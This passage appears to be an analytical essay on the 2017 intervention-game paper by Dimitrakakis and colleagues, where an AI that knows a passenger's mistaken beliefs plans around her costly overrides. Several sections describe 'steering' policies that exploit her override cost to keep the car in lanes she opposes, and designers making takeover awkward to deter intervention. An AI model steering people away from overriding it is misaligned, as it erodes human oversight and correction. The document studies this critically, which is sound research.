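| Override cost | Naive AI | Human alone | Informed AI, pure policy | Informed AI, mixed policy |
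|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that is wrong about the road can still benefit from knowing the human's beliefs. When overriding has a cost of 3, proposing the medium lane yields 3.5 instead of 3, because the effort she saves outweighs the loss from the worse lane. The mixed policy has no such benefit. It leaves her almost indifferent between overriding and doing nothing, and her estimates are now correct, so the two options are worth almost the same. Under either policy, though, the AI uses what it knows about her to keep the car in lanes worse than the one she wants.

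When overriding has a cost of 7, she stays in the fast lane, where half the trips end in an accident. The definitions above do not count this as a missed override, because the true advantage of the slow lane is only 6. If taking over really requires an effort of 7, she is right to do nothing. But suppose the effort is only 3, and a designer has added the other 4 by making the takeover procedure slow and awkward to discourage needless interventions. The extra cost then blocks a needed correction and reduces the result from 3 to 0.

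The human truly misses an override only when she underestimates the benefit of taking over. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% in the fast lane and 10% in the medium lane, when the true figures are still 50% and 25%. She then values the fast, medium and slow lanes at 6, 6.2 and 6, so she does not take over, because the medium lane's advantage of 0.2 is less than the cost of 3. Its true advantage over the fast lane is 3.5, so overriding to the medium lane would have gained her 0.5 after that cost. Moving to the slow lane would have gained her 3, but she would not have chosen it even if taking over had been free.

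### What a higher cost does

A higher cost prevents both good and bad overrides, so its effect depends on who is right and how often. It stops the overrides with the smallest perceived advantage, which is useful if the human's strongest objections are also her soundest, but they may not be. In the three-lane example, when the AI is right, a cost of 3 stops her from overriding the AI's choice of the medium lane and moving to a lane worse by 1.82, but it lets her override the choice of the fast lane and move to a lane worse by 3.6.

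Suppose that the road is as dangerous as the human believes on a share $w$ of trips and as safe as the AI believes on the rest, and that neither of them can tell which trips are which. An informed AI with a pure policy then gets the following results:

| Override cost | Lane the AI proposes | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 6 |
| 3 | Medium | 7.82 − 4.32$w$ |
| 7 | Fast | 9.6 − 9.6$w$ |

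The highest cost is best if the human is right on fewer than 34% of trips, the middle cost if she is right on between 34% and 42%, and the lowest if she is right on more than 42%. She never overrides in any of these cases, so the cost affects the result only by changing which lanes the AI can choose without her overriding it. If the AI is naive and the cost is 3, she overrides it on every trip, and the value is 3. Raising the cost to 7 then helps unless she is right on more than 69% of trips.

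Dimitrakakis and colleagues say the cost has a "tempering effect" because the human takes over less often when it is high. This helps in their simulations, where the human is always the one who is wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same effect does harm. When the human's fixed cost rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the human spent less time in control, and incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 in runs the AI started and from 4.93 to 6.13 in runs the human started. The paper also notes that savings in cost can improve the overall objective even when incidents increase. The same applies to the passenger who rightly does nothing at a cost of 7.

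Designers may be tempted to adjust the cost according to how often people intervene. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) offers a guideline of this kind, with thresholds for the human's probability of overriding. If each side has a single switching cost, $H$ for the human and $A$ for the machine, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + A}$$

The threshold is one-half if the two costs are equal and three-quarters if the human's cost is three times the machine's. When people override less often than the threshold, the guideline is to alert them or reduce the switching costs. When they consistently override more often, they may be intervening too much, and the designer could try to build their trust in the machine. Banik and Hovakimyan have a similar threshold for $p$, the chance that an attempted override succeeds. In one of their simulations, overriding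 became worthwhile only when $p$ reached about 0.68, and at 0.9 it was the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

However, the rate of overriding doesn't show whether the overrides help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. If the AI gets two of three yes-or-no decisions right and the person overrides its one mistake, all three final decisions are right, but if she overrides one of its correct answers instead, only one is. The override rate is one in three either way, so a designer who knows only the rate can't tell whether to raise or lower the cost of overriding.

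## Planning over many steps when the AI knows the human's model

An informed AI can always copy a naive one. Even if it knows that the human fears the fast lane, it can still propose the fast lane, so its best policy is never worse than the naive policy. Dimitrakakis and colleagues state this as Lemma 2 of their paper, together with an upper limit. Let $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ be the policies that would be best if the human shared the AI's model, $\pi_1^*$ the informed AI's best policy, and $\pi_2^B(\pi_1)$ the human's best response to $\pi_1$. Then

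$$u_1(\bar\pi_1, \bar\pi_2) \;\ge\; u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^B(\pi_1^*)) \;\ge\; u_1(\bar\pi_1, \pi_2^B(\bar\pi_1))$$

The value on the left is the joint optimum, which the AI could be sure of reaching only if it also chose the human's actions. In the three-lane example with an override cost of 3, the three values are 9.6, about 8.07 and 3. At a cost of 7, all three are 9.6 because the human no longer overrides anything.

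Lemma 2 gives the order of the three values but not the distances between them. It also assumes that the AI has the correct model and finds its best policy, which is much harder over many steps than in a single choice of lane.

### Influence

To estimate the distances, Dimitrakakis and colleagues measure how much a player's actions can change what happens next. They compare two actions by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each next state. The sum is 0 if the actions have the same effect and 2 if they never lead to the same state. The influence of player $i$ in state $s$, according to player $j$'s model, is the largest such difference that $i$ can make by changing actions while the other player's action $a_{-i}$ stays fixed:

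$$I_{i,j}(s) = \max_{a_{-i}} \max_{a_i, a_i'} \left\| \mu_j(\cdot \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \mu_j(\cdot \mid s, a_i', a_{-i}) \right\|_1$$

Suppose two lanes lead to the same place at the same speed, but one has a 2% risk of an accident and the other 1%. The AI's choice between them changes the probabilities of an accident and of a safe arrival by 0.01 each, so its true influence is 0.02. A human who multiplies every risk by 25 compares 50% with 25%, so in her model the AI's influence is 0.5.

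The definition gives the AI full influence even in a state where the human always overrides it, because the definition takes the maximum over all the human's actions, including the null action.

The distance between two policies combines influence with how differently the policies behave:

$$\|\pi_i - \pi_i'\|_{\mu_j} = \max_s \|\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_i'(\cdot \mid s)\|_1 \, I_{i,j}(s)$$

In the example, always taking the riskier lane and tossing a coin between the lanes are 0.02 apart by the true model and 0.5 apart by the human's. Lemma 3 turns this distance into a limit on how much the payoff can change when the AI changes its policy and the human does not change hers:

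$$u_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) - u_i(\pi_1', \pi_2) \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \|\pi_1 - \pi_1'\|_{\mu_i}$$

The fraction comes from bounding the lost reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so total discounted future reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. If a change of policy shifts the probabilities of the next state by $d$, it can reduce that total by at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. The same shift can happen at every later step, which multiplies the limit by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

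### How much can a naive AI lose?

Lemma 4 limits the loss from planning as if the human shared the AI's model. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two players' models, over all states and pairs of actions, and let $k = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. For any fixed pair of policies, the reasoning behind Lemma 3 also shows that the two players' payoffs differ by at most $kd$. If $\pi_2^B$ is the human's best response to the naive policy, then

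$$u_1(\bar\pi_1, \pi_2^B) \ge u_2(\bar\pi_1, \pi_2^B) - kd \ge u_2(\bar\pi_1, \bar\pi_2) - kd \ge u_1(\bar\pi_1, \bar\pi_2) - 2kd$$

The first and last steps switch from one model to the other. The middle step holds because, under the human's own model, $\pi_2^B$ is at least as good for her as the response the AI expected. A naive AI therefore loses at most $2kd$ compared with the joint optimum.

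One NIPS reviewer of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues got no intuition for how tight such bounds were, and another could not tell whether they were trivial. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the simulations, $k = 380$, so the bound allows a loss of 760 times the difference between the models. (The conference proceedings omit $\gamma$ from the numerator, which makes it 800. A copy on Dimitrakakis and colleagues' Harvard site includes it.) But with rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 20. The bound is therefore uninformative once the difference passes about 0.026, which corresponds to a disagreement of 1.3 percentage points about the risk of an accident.

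In the two-lane example, the human estimates the risk at 25% when the true risk is 5%. The difference between the models is 0.4, and the bound allows a loss of up to 304. If she overestimates every risk by a factor of 25, the bound is informative only when the true risk at each step is below about 1 in 1,800.

Part of the problem is the method of proof. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, shows that standard bounds of this kind are loose, and become vacuous at high discount factors, because of how they treat errors in probability that compound over time. We can count the compounding more carefully here. Imagine the same trip under both models. At each step, the two versions can stay identical with probability at least $1 - d/2$. If we treat all reward after they separate as lost, the difference in value is at most

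$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d/2)}$$

Where Lemma 4 allows a loss of the full 20, this comes to 4, and doubling it for the two switches of model gives a maximum loss of 8. The improved bound still becomes uninformative when the disagreement about the probability of an accident reaches about 5 percentage points, which is much smaller than the disagreements that make the examples interesting.

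Dimitrakakis and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how the human responds instead of what she believes. It multiplies $k$ by the distance, under the AI's model, between her actual response and the one the AI wanted. This bound is better when her errors don't lead to overrides. In the three-lane example at a cost of 7, her model is very wrong but the bound is correctly zero. But if she overrides and her choice completely changes the next state, the distance is 4 and the bound is 1,520.

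This version also needs an extra term for the override cost. Suppose two lanes are identical, but the human believes one is dangerous and moves the car to the other. Under the AI's model she has no influence, so the bound on the loss is zero, but the pair still lose the override cost $c$. A footnote in the paper extends the results to rewards that depend on actions by rescaling those rewards, but rescaling alone doesn't fix this case.

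### A guaranteed gain from knowing her model

Theorem 1 concerns how much the AI can gain over the naive policy. Suppose a naive AI approaches a junction in the right-hand lane, planning to go straight on, and the human always takes the wheel at the last moment to turn left. If the AI could count on her to keep doing this, it would move to the left-hand lane earlier. Call her response to the naive policy $\hat\pi_2$, and call the AI's best policy against that response $\hat\pi_1$. The potential gain is

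$$\Delta = u_1(\hat\pi_1, \hat\pi_2) - u_1(\bar\pi_1, \hat\pi_2)$$

But she may respond differently once the AI changes lanes early. In the theorem, the AI therefore uses a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the naive policy and $1-\alpha$ on $\hat\pi_1$, with $\alpha$ large enough that she keeps her response. Let $\delta$ be how much better that response is than her next-best pure policy under her own model when the AI follows the naive policy. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the distances between $\bar\pi_1$ and $\hat\pi_1$ under the AI's model and hers.

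By Lemma 3, switching from the naive policy to the mixture changes her estimate of any response by at most $k(1-\alpha)D_2$. Her current response could fall by that much while another rises by the same amount, so she keeps it as long as $2k(1-\alpha)D_2$ is less than $\delta$. The AI can thus set $1-\alpha$ to (just below) $\delta/(2kD_2)$. Compared with a full switch to $\hat\pi_1$, the mixture then gives up at most $k\alpha D_1$, which leaves a gain of at least

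$$\Delta - k\alpha D_1 = \Delta - kD_1 + \frac{\delta}{2}\,\frac{D_1}{D_2}$$

If $\delta$ is larger than $2kD_2$, the AI can switch completely and the gain is just $\Delta$.

The guarantee is larger when the change of policy looks small to the human, because she then tolerates more of it. But by Lemma 3, $\Delta$ cannot exceed $kD_1$, so the guarantee is positive only if the last term exceeds the shortfall, $kD_1 - \Delta$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 1 and both distances are 0.04, as for two pure policies in a state where the AI's influence is only 0.02. With $k = 380$, the shortfall is 14.2, while $\delta/2$ is at most 10. The theorem then guarantees no gain, although the AI may still be able to achieve one.

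Theorem 1 also leaves out the most important gain in the three-lane example, which the informed AI gets by persuading the human not to override. The theorem covers only what the AI can gain by working around an override that still happens. If the human's move to the slow lane is fixed, nothing the AI proposes makes a difference, so $\Delta$ is zero.

### A promise about a later step

On a longer trip, the AI can also influence whether the human overrides it early by committing to what it will do later. Suppose a car reaches the last exit before a mountain road (state $S$). The AI will drive on, but the human can force it to take the exit. The exit is worth 2 and overriding here costs 1, so she would be left with 1. If she lets the car drive on, it comes to a fork (state $X$), where the AI can take a tunnel (action $a$) or a pass (action $b$). The tunnel is truly worth 5, but she expects 0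 from it. Both players value the pass at 4. Overriding at the fork costs 10, so she never does it. There is no discounting.

| The AI's policy at the fork | What she expects if the car drives on | What she does at the exit | True value from $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the tunnel | 0 | Takes the exit | 1 |
| Always the pass | 4 | Nothing | 4 |
| The tunnel 74% of the time | 1.04 | Nothing | 4.74 |

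Suppose the AI plans by working backwards from the end, as it would for a lone driver. At the fork, the human can no longer usefully interfere, so the tunnel is the best choice. One step earlier, she foresees the tunnel and takes the exit. The result is 1, when a commitment to the pass would have given 4, and a mixture can come as close as we like to 4.75. (If the AI could take the exit itself, free of charge, working backwards would give 2 with a pure policy and just under 3.5 with a mixed one.)

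The AI needs a commitment because it would rather break its promise once the car is at the fork. A trip that starts at the fork has no exit ahead, so the best policy is to take the tunnel for 5. Therefore, no policy that depends only on the present state is best from both starting points. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper states that this can happen in a multi-view decision process, and the counterexample in its proof has an optimal policy that depends on which states the players have visited. The optimal policy here also depends on the states visited. An AI with a memory could take the tunnel when the trip began at the fork and keep its promise when the trip came past the exit. If half of all trips began in each place, it would average just under 4.875, compared with just under 4.75 for the best policy without memory.

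The car's movement along the road is still Markov, but the human's decision at the exit depends on the AI's plans for later steps, so the car's current state $S$ isn't enough to predict what she will do. Dimitrakakis and colleagues note that the game becomes Markov again only if the state includes the AI's whole remaining commitment. There are infinitely many possible commitments, so planning this way is impractical.

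The problem also arises when the players agree about the world. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, prove that revising even one step of a leader's policy by backward induction can lose the optimal commitment, even if the calculation uses the follower's correct long-term values. Their example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either continue or end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. A leader who works backwards ends the game at once and gets 1 while the follower gets 0, although they could have got 2 and 4 respectively.

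### Is the planning problem hard?

A planner could search over whole policies instead of working backwards, but there are far too many of them. Dimitrakakis and colleagues argue that no efficient method is likely to exist for multi-view decision processes in general. Their argument rests on a proof by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, that finding the best commitment in a stochastic game is NP-hard. A fast method for every such game would therefore also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The result holds whether the leader's policy depends on the present state alone, on a fixed number of past steps, or on everything that has happened. Since any two-player stochastic game can be quickly converted into a multi-view decision process, planning in those processes is NP-hard too.

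The paper's argument covers the wider class of multi-view decision processes. Intervention games are only one kind, and a special case of a hard problem can be easy. To see whether the argument extends to them, we can look at how Letchford and colleagues prove the result for a leader with unlimited memory.

They start from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most $W$. In their game, the follower can quit at the start, at a loss of $W$, or continue, in which case chance picks one of the items. She can then accept an outcome that gives the leader a gain equal to the item's value and her a loss equal to its weight, or refuse and let the leader decide the outcome. (They multiply these payoffs by the number of items so that her average loss is a sum of weights.) The leader can get her to accept by committing to make a refusal equally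 bad for her. But each such threat makes continuing less attractive, and she quits if the weights of the items with threats add up to more than $W$. Choosing the best threats therefore means solving the knapsack problem.

This looks much like the choice between the exit and the mountain road, with many forks instead of one. In each state of the knapsack game, only one player has a choice, and override costs can produce the same effect. A prohibitive cost leaves the decision to the AI, while a tiny cost leaves it to the human if all the AI's actions in that state have the same effect. Different beliefs about the odds of a good outcome can replace conflicting payoffs. The definition of an intervention game allows all of this, which suggests that planning in these games is also NP-hard. Dimitrakakis and colleagues don't make this argument, and it would need some further steps to cover games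 that come directly from an MDP, because in those games the AI has the same actions as the human in every state.

NP-hardness concerns exact solutions to the worst cases. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues show in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* that some hard games of this type have efficient approximations. If the players take turns and the game is a tree, meaning that only one route leads to each state, their algorithm can find a commitment as close to the best one as desired, even when the game includes chance events. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the game and the accuracy required. However, the players in the 2017 intervention game move simultaneously, which makes the problem NP-hard even without chance events, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient approximation exists in that case. A long trip is also impractical to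 represent as a tree, because two possible next states at each of 100 steps give $2^{100}$ routes.

Planning can be easier when the leader can also commit to sending the follower signals as the game proceeds. Bošanský and colleagues find efficient exact methods for several kinds of game with such signals. But according to *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024), the problem stays NP-hard if a mediator instead recommends a complete strategy to each player at the start.

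Signals can also improve the leader's result. In one of Letchford and colleagues' games, the follower can take a sure payoff of 1 or go on to a second state, where she must guess the leader's choice. A leader who hides that choice gets nothing. If the leader commits to announcing it when she arrives, going on becomes worth slightly more than 1 to her, and the leader gets almost 1. In the earlier single lane choice, the AI did better when the human could not see its pick, but on a longer trip, promising to tell her later may persuade her not to intervene now.

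### Working backwards anyway

Dimitrakakis and colleagues settle for an approximate method, which is backward induction with two sets of values. At the last step, both players value a state at its reward. At each earlier step $t$, the algorithm calculates the value of every pair of actions for each player, using that player's own model:

$$Q_{i,t}(s, a_1, a_2) = \rho(s, a_1, a_2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mu_i(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, V_{i,t+1}(s')$$

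The subscript on $\mu_i$ is essential. The conference proceedings print it correctly, but the Harvard copy prints $\mu_1$ for both players. Code based on that copy would give the human the AI's beliefs. The two sets of values are equal at the last step and would then stay equal at every earlier step, so the result would be the naive plan.

The AI next has to choose its probabilities for the current step. The algorithm considers each human action $a_2$ in turn and looks for the policy that has the highest true value among those that make $a_2$ her best response. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly:

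$$\max_{\pi_1} \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, Q_{1,t}(s, a_1, a_2)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, Q_{2,t}(s, a_1, a_2) \ge \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, Q_{2,t}(s, a_1, \hat a_2) \quad \text{for every } \hat a_2$$

with probabilities that are at least 0 and add up to 1. What the AI wants to maximize uses its own values, while the constraint uses hers.

In the three-lane example at a cost of 3, the human can do nothing or override to any of the lanes, so there are four linear programs. Let $f$, $m$ and $s$ be the AI's probabilities for the fast, medium and slow lanes. To get her to do nothing, the AI maximizes

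$$9.6f + 7.82m + 6s \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0f + 3.5m + 6s \ge 6 - 3$$

The right-hand side is what she expects from moving to the slow lane herself. The solution is for the AI to take the fast lane one time in seven and the medium lane otherwise, which gives it a value of about 8.07. If the AI instead lets her override to the slow lane, it gets 3. The other two programs have no solution, because she always expects more from overriding to the slow lane than to another lane. The algorithm keeps the best result, records a value of 8.07 for the AI and 3 for the human, and moves back one step.

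This takes little computation. For a road with 50 states and a horizon of 100 steps, the algorithm would solve 20,000 linear programs, each with only three unknown probabilities. To find a pure policy, the algorithm tries each of the AI's actions instead of solving a linear program.

The programs don't quite match the paper's rule that ties count against the AI. The "≥" in the constraint lets the AI choose a policy that leaves the human exactly indifferent, and the programs then assume she responds as the AI wants. Requiring her preferred response to be better than the alternatives by a small margin would fix this and barely reduce the value.

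One NIPS reviewer doubted that backward induction could work here. When the players' payoffs differ, a later stage may have several equilibria with different values, so it is unclear which value to carry back to the previous stage. Commitment answers this objection except for ties, which a margin resolves. As Letchford and colleagues point out, a leader who commits avoids the problem of selecting an equilibrium because it makes the selection itself.

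The same reviewer expected the solution to involve policies that keep changing over time, and the published text says this can happen. On a trip with no fixed end, the algorithm may cycle among several policies and never settle on one. The text describes the algorithm's output as "subgame perfect", which means that at every step the AI has the best plan for the rest of the trip, given that it will also plan this way at later steps. This reasonably describes an AI that can commit to its next move but not to later ones. Such an AI takes the tunnel at the mountain fork, so the human takes the exit.

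Another reviewer objected that the method had no guarantee on how far it falls short of the best policy, and the published paper still has none. The mountain road example shows that a useful general guarantee is impossible. If the exit is worth only 1.01, the human is left with 0.01 after overriding, which she prefers to the 0 she expects from the tunnel. Working backwards then gives 0.01, while the best commitment gives almost 5.

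The pure version can even do worse than a naive AI, despite Lemma 2. Suppose an exit comes before the three-lane highway, and the exit is truly worth 12 but the human expects only 3.2 from it. Overriding costs 0.1 at the exit and 3 on the highway. A naive AI takes the exit. If the human overrode it, the AI would then choose the fast lane, and she would have to override it again, leaving her with 2.9. This is less than the 3.2 she expects from the exit, so she accepts the exit, which yields 12.

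An informed AI that works backwards with pure policies would choose the medium lane on the highway, because the human tolerates it. But this makes the highway worth 3.5 to her, or 3.4 after an override at the exit, so she would now override the AI if it took the exit. The AI's best remaining option is to drive on, for 7.82. The best informed policy would be to copy the naive AI, as Lemma 2 implies, but the algorithm misses it because it doesn't account for how a choice on the highway affects what she does at the exit. Nothing this bad appeared in the 2017 simulations, where both versions of the algorithm did considerably better than the naive AI.

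A newer method by Dibangoye and colleagues can get within any chosen distance of the optimum, although the problem remains NP-hard for leaders restricted to pure policies without memory. For each of the leader's partial plans, the method tracks every situation that the follower's possible responses could have led to, and it assigns a value only when the plan is complete. The AI could then still consider the pass after working out that the tunnel is better at the fork. The method assumes that the players share one transition model but have different rewards, whereas in an intervention game they share rewards but have different transition models. It would therefore have to track the odds under both models before it could plan for overrides.

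### Help or steering?

An AI that plans around a person's overrides is trying to change what she does, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues call its policies "steering" policies. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* covers this work and two later projects by the Multi-Agent Systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, all co-authored by Goran Radanovic. It describes one form of steering as an adversarial attack by the AI on the human. In this form, the AI changes the person's environment, either by making some of her actions require more effort or by changing how much influence she seems to have. The AI in an intervention game does neither, since it only chooses its own actions. But a designer who makes the override procedure slow and awkward is making one of her actions require more effort.

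The article also argues for steering. It reports that, even though the players share a goal, making one of them more accurate can worsen the joint result unless that player allows for the other's errors. Ignoring the human's reaction leads to overrides that benefit neither player. In the three-lane example with an override cost of 3, the human is better off with an informed AI than with a naive one, by both models. The naive AI leaves her with 3, both in truth and by her own estimate. The informed AI proposes the medium lane, which yields 7.82, though she expects 3.5.

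The mixed policy is harder to defend on these grounds. It adds the fast lane until she is almost indifferent between accepting and overriding, so by her own estimate nearly all of her gain disappears. On the mountain road, a commitment to the pass gives her an expected 4, while the best mixture gives her barely more than the 1 she would get by taking the exit. The AI uses her override cost to find out how much she will put up with. This isn't deception, because the model assumes that she knows the policy, but a real passenger may not realize that the car takes the tunnel on three trips out of four.

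A designer could insist that the AI never choose a policy that the human considers worse than driving alone. In the three-lane example, however, she expects 6 from driving alone, and only the slow lane meets that standard. Under the true odds, the AI would then be useless, since she could have taken the slow lane without it. The AI can improve on her result only by acting against her judgment, which is justified if its model of the road is better than hers, as the 2017 game assumes.

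## Simulations of a highway and of a food and shelter task

The earlier examples used invented numbers and had only a few decisions each. Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested their approximate version of backward induction on two longer tasks. Both last 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, and in both the AI has the correct transition model and the human overestimates a risk.

By Lemma 2, the best informed policy does at least as well as the naive one. It also does at least as well as the human's own policy, because an informed AI can propose what she would have done, giving her no reason to override it. But backward induction can miss the best policy, so neither result was guaranteed in the simulations.

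### The highway and the grid

In the highway simulation, a car travels from a start to a destination along one of several lanes. Each lane is a chain of intermediate states with some chance of an accident, which is higher in faster lanes. Rewards range from −10 to 10. The human overestimates the probability of an accident by some factor, so she prefers a slower lane than the best one.

The true risk has to be small for this to make sense, since multiplying a 4% risk by 25 gives 100%. But small risks add up over a trip. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per step, a car that spends 20 steps in a lane has an accident on 2% of trips. A human who puts the risk at 25 in 1,000 per step expects an accident on 40% of trips.

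The other task is adapted from one that *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) used to study software agents with limited planning ability. In the original task, an agent moves around a maze of nine squares. It is rewarded for eating food, which appears in one of three places, and penalized for each step that its shelter is broken. The shelter breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and stays broken until the agent returns to it. One move in ten goes in a random direction. The two goals conflict, because the agent does best at finding food by roaming the maze and best at maintaining the shelter by never leaving it.

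Dimitrakakis and colleagues enlarged the maze to a grid of 5 × 5 squares, put the food in one of five places at the top and allowed diagonal moves. Rewards range from −1 to 1. The human overestimates how often moves go wrong, especially diagonal ones. The error parameter sets how close her beliefs are to a uniform distribution, in which a move is equally likely to end anywhere. In a later version of the task by Çelikok and colleagues, with an error of 0.25, she expects 35% of straight moves and 60% of diagonal moves to fail, while the true rate is 10% for both.

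Her distrust of diagonal moves can lead to worse results because opposite corners of the grid are four diagonal moves apart but eight straight ones. The longer route leaves less time to eat and more time for the shelter to break. If the shelter breaks as often as in the original maze and no move fails, it survives a round trip between the corners 43% of the time with diagonal moves but only 19% of the time with straight ones.

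### Six conditions

The simulations compare six combinations of AI and human:

| Condition | The AI | The human |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | Has the correct model | Has the correct model |
| PURE | Knows the human's error and uses a pure policy | Has the wrong model |
| MIXED | Knows the human's error and may use a mixed policy | Has the wrong model |
| STAT | Knows the human's error and repeats a single policy from PURE at every step | Has the wrong model |
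| NAIVE | Has the correct model and assumes the human does too | Has the wrong model |
| HUMAN | Has the human's wrong model | Has the wrong model |

OPT is the joint optimum from Lemma 2. In OPT and HUMAN, the two players agree about everything, so the human never overrides. HUMAN therefore gives the same result as a human in full control with no override cost.

In NAIVE, the AI must be wrongly assuming that the human has the correct model. The paper's definition, "The AI assumes that the human's model is correct", could also mean that the AI adopts her false beliefs. But then NAIVE would be identical to HUMAN, whereas the paper reports that she overrides the AI in NAIVE.

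Dimitrakakis and colleagues included STAT because backward induction produces a separate policy for each of the 100 steps. Changing policy can be useful near the end, when there is no point in setting out for food that is too far away. STAT instead applies one policy throughout, the best that PURE used in its first 25 steps.

They then varied one quantity at a time. When they varied the human's error, they fixed the cost parameter at 0.15 on the highway and 0.1 on the grid. When they varied the cost, they fixed her error at a factor of 25 on the highway and at 0.25 on the grid.

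### What the AI gains by knowing her error

PURE, MIXED and STAT did much better than NAIVE and HUMAN in both tasks. Their results were close to OPT's when the human's error was small and fell further behind as the error grew.

The informed AI gains by finding compromises, such as proposing the medium lane in the three-lane example. On the grid, it can move diagonally wherever the human minds this less than the effort of overriding, and move straight elsewhere. A larger error makes such compromises harder to find, because more of the AI's best actions look bad enough to her that she would override them.

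The grid may have been a favorable test for backward induction, because a player can undo almost any mistake by walking back. The AI's promises about later steps therefore probably matter less there than at the last exit before a mountain road.

### When the correct model does worse

At low override costs, NAIVE did worse than HUMAN. In HUMAN, the AI follows the policy the human wants. In NAIVE, it follows a better one, but she overrides it until she gets the policy she wants anyway, and both players bear the cost. If she overrides at all 100 steps, the total discounted cost is almost 20 times that of a single override. At 0.1 per override on the grid, this is about 2, as much as two items of food at the highest possible reward.

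The two conditions have the same human and differ only in the AI's model, so replacing the AI's wrong model with the correct one made the joint result worse.

The comparison favors HUMAN, however, because HUMAN counts no effort for the person. Someone who drives an ordinary car has to watch the road and steer all the way. If that took as much effort per step as overriding, a naive AI that the driver overrode at every step would be no worse than an ordinary car. The simulations do show that a naive AI can be worse than an AI that drives the way she likes.

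This finding would also hold if the human, rather than the AI, had the correct model. She would still override a naive AI to get her own policy, and the result would still be that policy minus the cost of overriding. The finding would hold in other tasks too, as long as people override to get what they want, overriding takes effort, and the effort doesn't deter them.

### What a higher cost changed

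As the cost of overriding rose, every condition except HUMAN came closer to OPT. On the grid, this is because the human stops making overrides that no longer seem worth the effort to her. Once she makes none, NAIVE, PURE and MIXED give the same result as OPT. HUMAN doesn't improve because it had no overrides to begin with.

Judging by the plots, this deterrent seems to have been strong. Dimitrakakis and colleagues varied the cost of overriding on the grid up to about 0.5, and the vertical axis of the plot runs only from 0.5 to 3.5. If the cost and the results are in the same units, a human who overrode at every step at the highest cost would have lost almost 10, so even in NAIVE she must have left most of the AI's moves alone at that cost.

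When overriding is free, NAIVE and HUMAN give the same result. As the cost rises, a naive AI does worse until the cost is high enough to deter the human from overriding, as in the three-lane example.

The effect of the override cost is harder to isolate on the highway, because the same parameter also sets the cost of driving slowly. Suppose a road has two lanes, again with invented numbers. At each step, the slow lane is safe but loses $c$ in time, and overriding also costs $c$. The fast lane loses no time, but 1 step in 2,000 ends in an accident, which costs 20. The true expected loss in the fast lane is therefore 0.01 per step, but a human who overestimates the risk by a factor of 25 expects to lose 0.25. The true losses per step are as follows.

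| $c$ | OPT | NAIVE | HUMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

At the lowest value of $c$, the slow lane's time penalty is so small that the AI also chooses that lane, so the human has nothing to override. When $c$ is 0.05 or 0.1, she overrides the AI, and the pair lose twice as much as in HUMAN. She stops once $c$ passes 0.125, partly because of the effort and partly because the slow lane has become less attractive to her. If the time penalty had stayed at 0.05, she would have kept overriding until the effort reached 0.2. Losses in HUMAN also grow steadily with $c$ in this example, even though nobody overrides the AI there.

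A highway built this way would bring NAIVE closer to OPT even if effort mattered less than it seems to. The grid is better evidence that the cost itself deters the human from overriding, because its cost parameter affects only overriding.

### How little randomizing added

MIXED did slightly better than PURE. In the three-lane example, the gain from mixing ranged from zero to 1.27 across different costs, depending on how much more risk the human would have tolerated than the best pure policy imposed. A longer task has many states, so a pure policy can take risks in the states where the human minds them least and be cautious in the rest, which probably leaves less to gain from mixing.

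The algorithm also misses gains that depend on a promise about a later step, such as a promise to take the mountain tunnel on only some trips. The simulations therefore measure this method's gain from mixing at each step, which may be much smaller than the gain from the best mixed commitment.

PURE and STAT had similar results, which Dimitrakakis and colleagues take as a sign that backward induction usually settles on a single policy. They may be right, but discounting would hide many exceptions. The first 25 steps carry about 73% of the total weight and the last 25 carry less than 2%, so PURE could change its policy late in the run with hardly any effect on its score.

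The success of STAT may be the most useful of these results for a designer. A single pure policy that never changes over the trip achieved nearly all of the benefit, and it is much easier for a driver to learn than a set of probabilities that changes at each step.

### Ideal conditions

One NIPS reviewer of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues called the experiments "cursory" and found it "nigh on impossible to work out what is going on". Another thought the experiments complemented the theory nicely, though some details were unclear.

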